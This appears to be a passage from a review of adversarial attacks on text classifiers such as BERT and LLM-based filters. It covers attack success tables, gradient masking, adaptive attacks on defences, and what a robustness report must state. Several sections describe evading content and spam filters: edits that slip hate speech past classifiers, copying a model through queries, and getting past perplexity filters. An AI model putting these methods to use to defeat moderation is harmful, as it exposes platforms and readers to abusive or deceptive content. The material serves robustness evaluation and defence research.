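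Guo and colleagues cite this risk of exposure in *LBA* but do not test whether a service would detect the attack, so they report no rate for detecting it from text query histories. Checking query histories would also produce false positives, because writers resubmit corrected drafts and companies send templated messages. An attacker could respond by spreading the queries across several accounts.

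### Whether noticing stops an attack

An inspector's suspicion matters only if it leads to action. Suppose that attackers edited 100 of the 10,000 reviews on a website, and that a moderator suspected edited and genuine reviews at the rates Dyrmishi and colleagues found. The moderator would suspect about 60 of the edited reviews and about 2,120 of the genuine ones. Deleting every suspected review would remove about 35 genuine reviews for each edited one, so the site would probably need stronger evidence before acting.

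An attack can also fail without being detected. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) presents a model that learns to remove adversarial edits by rewriting the text before classification. Chai and colleagues use a language model to paraphrase each message several times, then average the classifier's scores for the message and its paraphrases. If an edited review scored 0.46 for positive and five paraphrases averaged 0.88, the overall score would be 0.81 and the review would again be classified as positive.

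This defence depends on the attacker preserving the meaning. Rewriting "a slow but stirring film" should produce other favourable reviews, which the classifier will probably label correctly. If the attacker had changed "moving" to "boring" instead of "stirring", the rewrites would be unfavourable too. Preserving the meaning is supposed to protect the attack, but it also gives the defender a way to undo it.

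*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* includes a simpler defence of this kind. The defence makes eight copies of each text and, in each copy, replaces 40% of the words that aren't stop words with random words that have similar vectors. It then adds up the logits for the eight copies and predicts the label with the highest total. The table shows TextFooler's success rates with and without this step. The last row also includes the training on random replacements described earlier.

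| Defence | TextFooler's success, AG News | TextFooler's success, Yelp | Clean accuracy, AG News | Clean accuracy, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 90.5% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Eight altered copies | 10.3% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 94.5% |
| Eight altered copies and extra training | 3.9% | 4.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |

The defence does not have to judge whether a text is suspicious, so no user is accused of an attack. Without the extra training, however, it lowers clean accuracy on AG News by almost seven percentage points. It also sets its replacement threshold to match the attacker's, which a real defender might not know, and an attack designed to account for the altered copies might do better.

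### Attackers who need not stay close to an original

Stealth constraints also assume that the attacker starts with a particular text and wants to stay close to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that defence research mostly studied artificial games unconnected to any specific security problem, and proposed describing attackers by their actual goals and constraints. A spammer, for example, can write a new message if the old one is blocked. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post that cites their paper, suggests that small-edit attacks are popular partly because a short equation can define them.

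Chen and colleagues argue that people posting offensive messages don't need to hide their edits as long as the filter accepts the message and readers understand it. To test this, they built ROCKET, an attack that has access only to the classifier's labels and uses tricks that need no expertise, such as adding a space inside a word, swapping two letters or adding harmless words at the end.

They tested it on BERT classifiers for ten datasets with a plausible security use. The table shows success rates and average query counts for five of these datasets. They also ran TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK without the scores these attacks normally rely on, which puts both at a disadvantage.

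| Task | ROCKET | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HSOL) | 72.4%; 19 queries | 10.4%; 78 queries | 56.8%; 139 queries |
| Computer-generated reviews (CGFake) | 97.2%; 37 queries | 18.2%; 360 queries | 94.6%; 401 queries |
| Sensitive information (EDENCE) | 84.5%; 21 queries | 23.9%; 95 queries | 90.3%; 141 queries |
| Satirical news (SATNews) | 4.4%; 324 queries | 2.9%; 1,889 queries | 30.6%; 5,102 queries |
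| Spam (Enron) | 6.5%; 57 queries | 0.1%; 682 queries | 1.4%; 2,955 queries |

ROCKET's crude edits worked well on some tasks and rarely on others. They seldom fooled the spam classifier. Hummel and colleagues got a similar result in a small test, where visible edits did not get any spam accepted.

The edits also preserved the sender's meaning better than synonym attacks did. Human annotators scored how well toxic messages kept their harmful meaning after each attack, where a score of 2 means that every message kept it. ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-ATTACK 0.35. An insult often depends on one particular word, so replacing that word with a rough synonym can remove the offence, while inserting a space in the middle leaves it readable. On disinformation, ROCKET's lead over TextFooler was small (1.78 to 1.71).

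These results support dropping the stealth requirement only for attackers whose readers will tolerate visible edits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news are more effective when fluent and natural, and Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same point about phishing.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) acknowledges that adversarial edits can produce text that rarely occurs in practice, so tests on such text may not predict performance in ordinary use well. It still considers robustness to rare and unnatural text critical when determined attackers are trying to spread fake news or antisocial content.

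Small edits are also useful in ways that don't depend on what real attackers do. Chen and colleagues accept that well-made synonym edits help researchers evaluate, explain and train models. If a classifier mislabels a newly written review, the cause could be the review's length, its subject, an ambiguous opinion or a particular word. If the classifier labels "a slow but moving film" correctly and "a slow but stirring film" incorrectly, the change of adjective caused the error. This comparison requires the true label to stay the same, but it is just as informative if a reader can tell that someone changed the word.

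## Which threat model a claim of robustness should rest on

An owner who calls a classifier robust makes a claim about every attack the threat model allows, including attacks nobody has tried. Testing the classifier against an attacker who has the weights can give a very different result from testing it against one who can only query it.

### The case for testing with full access

Weights may not stay secret, because an employee can copy them, an intruder can steal them, or the owner may decide to publish them. An outsider may not need the original weights. He et al. imitated a review classifier for an estimated $22 in queries and used the copy to find edits that fooled the original. Retraining a classifier after a leak may keep its old weaknesses, because adversarial examples often transfer between models built for the same task.

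Cryptographers have long designed ciphers to stay secure when an attacker knows everything except the key, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. By the same rule, a classifier's defence should hold up against an attacker who knows how it works. Otherwise, the defence depends on a secret that its owner may be unable to keep or replace.

Testing with full access also helps protect owners from overestimating a model's robustness, because a failed attack shows only that one search found no weakness. In the LBA experiments, TextFooler fooled BERT on 14% of short film reviews with 50 queries and on 73% with 150. A developer who stopped at 50 could have wrongly concluded that the model was robust. Experts make similar mistakes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, and got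 around seven of them.

### The case for testing from outside

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. When they presented the work in 2023, they reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents, and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

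They also studied phishing pages that a security company's detector had been unsure about. There were some 9,000 such pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. A small number of the rest used tricks known for decades.

This is weak evidence that attackers never use gradients. A successful attack may go unnoticed, and an incident report may not show how the attacker found the edit. The phishing sample also left out pages that the detector had classified as safe with high confidence, which is what a good gradient attack would aim for. Apruzzese and colleagues concede, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients in that field, but it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese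 and adds no new search.

Their argument about the system around the model is stronger. In Facebook's spam detection, as they describe it, the early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. Because the outcome depends on several layers and is delayed, a spammer doesn't get the quick answers that TextFooler needs. A white-box test of the bottom model alone would give little indication of how much spam gets through. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are part of larger pipelines.

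Query counts also don't measure the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. That is reasonable as long as the owner claims robustness only against those attackers.

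### When gradients hide a weakness

An attacker who has the weights and knows the whole system can run any black-box attack on a private copy, so the white-box threat model is at least as demanding as the black-box one. A particular white-box attack can still do worse than a black-box attack. For example, HotFlip's linear estimate can misjudge the effect of a swap that moves the embedding a long way, whereas TextFooler measures how each swap changes the score.

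Gradient masking can widen this gap. Suppose the owner of the classifier in the TextFooler example multiplies its final weights, *W*, by 50. This multiplies every logit by 50, so the highest logit stays the highest and every text keeps its label. For "a slow but moving film", the difference between the logits grows from 2.44 to 122. The positive score is then so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to exactly zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and HotFlip can no longer rank swaps.

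TextFooler also loses most of its guidance, because deleting "moving" now lowers the score only from 1 to about 0.99996. But the model still labels "a slow but stirring film" negative, so a label-only attack would find that edit as easily as before.

One warning sign of gradient masking is that a white-box attack does worse than an attack with less access to the model, as happened in the image experiments by Papernot and colleagues.

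### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Against the enlarged weights, the attacker would follow the gradient of the difference between the two logits instead of the gradient of the loss. This gradient is 50 times as large as before but points in the same direction, so HotFlip's original ranking returns. GBDA's margin loss uses this difference.

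Defences that use random changes call for a different kind of attack. An attacker who knew that Hauser and colleagues' defence sums the logits of randomly altered copies could privately generate many such copies, average their logits, and choose the edit that most reduces the correct label's average lead. TextFooler does not average logits this way, so its low success rate against the defence does not show how well the defence would resist an adaptive attack.

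An attacker can adapt to a defence without access to the model's weights. For example, an attacker who sees only labels but knows that a service adds random changes can submit each edit several times and keep the edit that fools the classifier most often. A threat model therefore has to state what the attacker knows about the defence separately from what access the attacker has to the model. No standard adaptive attack works against every defence, so a report also has to describe what the testers tried.

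### Gradient and query attacks on the same BERT models

*TextGrad* introduces a white-box attack and compares it with seven other attacks on the same fine-tuned classifiers. The attack gives each position in the text a probability of being changed and each candidate replacement a probability of being chosen. At each of 20 steps, it draws 20 edited texts, averages their gradients and adjusts the probabilities to produce fluent text that the classifier mislabels.

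The table shows results against BERT on SST-2 film-review sentences and AG News topics. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the perplexity of the edited texts (lower perplexity usually means more fluent text). BBA is a query attack that uses Bayesian optimisation. Greedy is a query attack that takes its replacements from the same source as TextGrad.

| Attack | Access | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
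| TextFooler | Scores | 82.8%; 431 | 59.4%; 487 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Scores | 86.4%; 411 | 62.4%; 561 |
| BAE | Scores | 86.6%; 287 | 68.0%; 519 |
| BBA | Scores | 86.0%; 421 | 74.7%; 147 |
| Greedy | Scores | 87.8%; 428 | 60.4%; 524 |
| HotFlip | Gradients | 56.1%; 278 | 49.3%; 398 |
| GBDA | Gradients | 85.7%; 314 | 70.3%; 457 |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 93.5%; 266 | 74.5%; 303 |

HotFlip used the same source of replacements as Greedy and had more access to the model, but it succeeded much less often. Against RoBERTa on SST-2, its success rate was 23.3%, compared with 91.1% for Greedy. Access to gradients did not make up for HotFlip's poorer search.

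TextGrad's lead over Greedy, 5.7 percentage points on SST-2 and 14.2 on AG News, is the table's closest measure of what gradients add, since the two also share a source of replacements. Some of the lead comes from extra effort. The query attacks could submit at most 2,000 texts, while TextGrad calculated 400 gradients per start and could restart up to ten times, although restarts were rarely needed. Without restarts, TextGrad's success rates were 90.3% and 68.9%, respectively. When random sampling was also removed, they fell to 78.3% and 54.2%, below Greedy's.

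The paper describes TextGrad as more successful than all the other attacks, but BBA was slightly more successful on AG News and produced much more fluent text. TextGrad's fluency depends little on its white-box access. The attack penalises improbable words and, when several of its final drafts fool the model, keeps the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. A black-box attacker could select drafts in the same way. The perplexity in the table is measured with a larger version of GPT-2.

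The attacks did not face equal limits on edits either. Most could change up to 25% of a text, while only penalties restrained GBDA. Human annotators also found that many of the edits changed the true label. Four of them judged 100 SST-2 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had successfully attacked, and on average they gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.8% of BAE's. If 43.5% held for all of TextGrad's successes, its success rate would fall from 93.5% to about 41%. This estimate is rough because the sample included only sentences on which both attacks had succeeded, but the drop is much larger than the gap between any two of the leading attacks.

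### A defence can pass the white-box test and fail the black-box one

*TextGrad* also reports how defended BERT models fared. The table shows SST-2 accuracy after two versions of adversarial training.

| Training | No attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| With TextFooler's examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
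| With TextGrad's examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

A developer who trained a model on TextFooler's examples and tested it only with TextFooler would report 49.7% accuracy under attack. TextGrad reduced the same model's accuracy to 16.0%, but the developer could have discovered the problem without gradients, because BERT-ATTACK and BAE reduced it to about 20%.

The bottom row shows the opposite mistake. The model trained on TextGrad's examples kept 50.6% accuracy against the white-box attack but only 27.6% against BERT-ATTACK. A report based on TextGrad alone would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 23 points. A better test would run several attacks on each text and count the text as safe only if all of them failed. The model's accuracy on that test would be at most 27.6%.

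The ASCC defence, which trains on altered embeddings instead of edited texts, shows signs of gradient masking. On SST-2, GBDA's success rate was 85.7% against ordinary BERT but 27.7% against the ASCC model, while TextFooler's hardly changed (82.8% and 83.5%). Someone who tested only with GBDA would have thought the defence worked well. GBDA searches through blends of embeddings, so ASCC's training may have obstructed that search without making the model any safer against real words. TextGrad still succeeded against the ASCC model 92.0% of the time, so at least one attack could still use the model's gradients.

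### What SemAttack reveals about access

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested one attack, SemAttack, both with and without the victim model's weights. The attack moves a text's embeddings in small steps towards a wrong label, then replaces each token with the nearest candidate from a short list of typos, WordNet synonyms and words that BERT uses in similar contexts. Without the weights, the attacker trains a substitute model on the victim's scores, attacks the substitute and submits the resulting text to the victim.

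The attacks targeted BERT models that predicted a Yelp review's rating from one to five stars with 70.6% accuracy. The published success rates appear to include reviews that the models had misclassified before the attack, because Wang and colleagues describe a published rate of 97.6% as a fall in accuracy to 2.4%. The fourth column of the table shows the rates recalculated using only reviews that the models originally classified correctly.

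| Attack | Access | Published rate | Recalculated rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAttack | Weights | 97.6% | 96.6% | 4.3% |
| HotFlip | Weights | 71.5% | 59.6% | 14.9% |
| SemAttack, through a substitute | Scores | 67.5% | 54.0% | 4.0% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Scores | 95.4% | 93.5% | 4.2% |
| TextFooler | Scores | 84.7% | 78.3% | 13.5% |

SemAttack scored about 43 points lower on the recalculated measure without access to the model's weights. Most of the drop is probably due to the loss of access, since the attack and its candidates stayed the same, although the black-box tests used a separately fine-tuned BERT. The paper's introduction reports a success rate above 90% for transferred attacks against BERT, which does not match the 67.5% here.

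BERT-ATTACK nearly matched the white-box version of SemAttack using only the victim's output scores. It considered 48 candidates for each word, compared with an average of about 12 for SemAttack. Wang and colleagues suggest that this larger choice explains its advantage over the substitute method, and add that some of its replacements were antonyms. The advantage could also come from querying the victim directly instead of relying on transfer, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

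Human ratings of language quality were almost identical, at 3.52 out of 5 for SemAttack and 3.51 for BERT-ATTACK. In a separate test, annotators chose the correct rating for 95.6% of original reviews and 93.9% of SemAttack's. This test of validity was easy because the only other option was the wrong rating the attack had aimed for, such as five stars for a one-star review. Annotators would probably have missed an edit that turned a one-star review into a two-star review.

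### Larger models and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers against GCG, the white-box attack that adds tokens to the end of a text. In each round they attacked the current model to create 200 new examples, then trained on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. In the 2025 version of their paper, further rounds brought GCG's success rate below 5% for models of every size, usually without reducing accuracy on clean text. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computation overall.

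This protection carried over to BEAST, a black-box attack that uses the model's scores to choose 25 tokens to add. Training on a weak attack, which ended the examples in random tokens, helped less. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less. A strong white-box attack is therefore useful for adversarial training even if the expected attacker has no access to gradients.

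How well adversarial training protected a model depended on where the attacker put the tokens. On spam, large Pythia models trained against tokens added at the end of the text also resisted most attacks that inserted them 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once for each model. If the threat model had allowed tokens only at the end, all of these models would have looked robust.

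BEAST also got past a perplexity filter on a sample of texts, because it draws its tokens from a language model and so avoids the most improbable ones. A filter that catches GCG's gibberish may therefore fail against an attacker who plans for the filter.

Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

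Evidence from 2026 on large language models used as classifiers comes mainly from black-box tests. Liang and colleagues found low attack success rates against fine-tuned Qwen2.5, which supports a claim of robustness to label-only attackers with 100 queries and few permitted changes. The study did not test attackers with access to the weights, so its results do not support a claim about them.

### What a robustness report must state

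A general claim of robustness should rest on the white-box threat model, because it is the only one that does not depend on keeping the classifier secret. The tests should include both gradient and black-box attacks, and the attackers should know about every defence. Black-box tests of the whole system can support a narrower claim about a deployed service. That claim should state the attacker's query budget, and the owner should withdraw it if the weights leak.

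Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, set out an unusually clear threat model for sentiment classifiers in Bangla, but even theirs leaves gaps. Measured against the five things a report needs to state, it looks like this:

- **Access:** the attacker sees labels and confidence scores. Ahmed and colleagues call one of their attacks grey-box, although it uses no weights or gradients and ranks words by removing each in turn, as TextFooler does. Listing what the attacker sees is clearer than relying on the name.
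- **Queries:** the threat model sets no limit.
- **Permitted edits:** a similarity score of at least 0.7 and, for the word-level attack, changes to at most 20% of the tokens.
- **Knowledge of the defence:** the defender may train on the attacks, but the threat model does not specify whether the attacker knows about this training.
- **Validity:** the similarity score stands in for the judgement of human readers.

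A complete report on a film-review classifier might state, with invented figures here, that the classifier labels 92% of 1,000 test reviews correctly, and that 41% remain correct against an attacker who has the weights and knows about the spelling corrector. It would name the attacks and count a review as safe only if all of them failed. It would also state that 63% remain correct against an outsider who sees scores and can submit 200 texts per review, and that both attackers may replace up to 10% of the words. Three readers would have labelled 200 of the successful edits without seeing the originals, and the report would state that 88% of those edits had kept the original review's true label.
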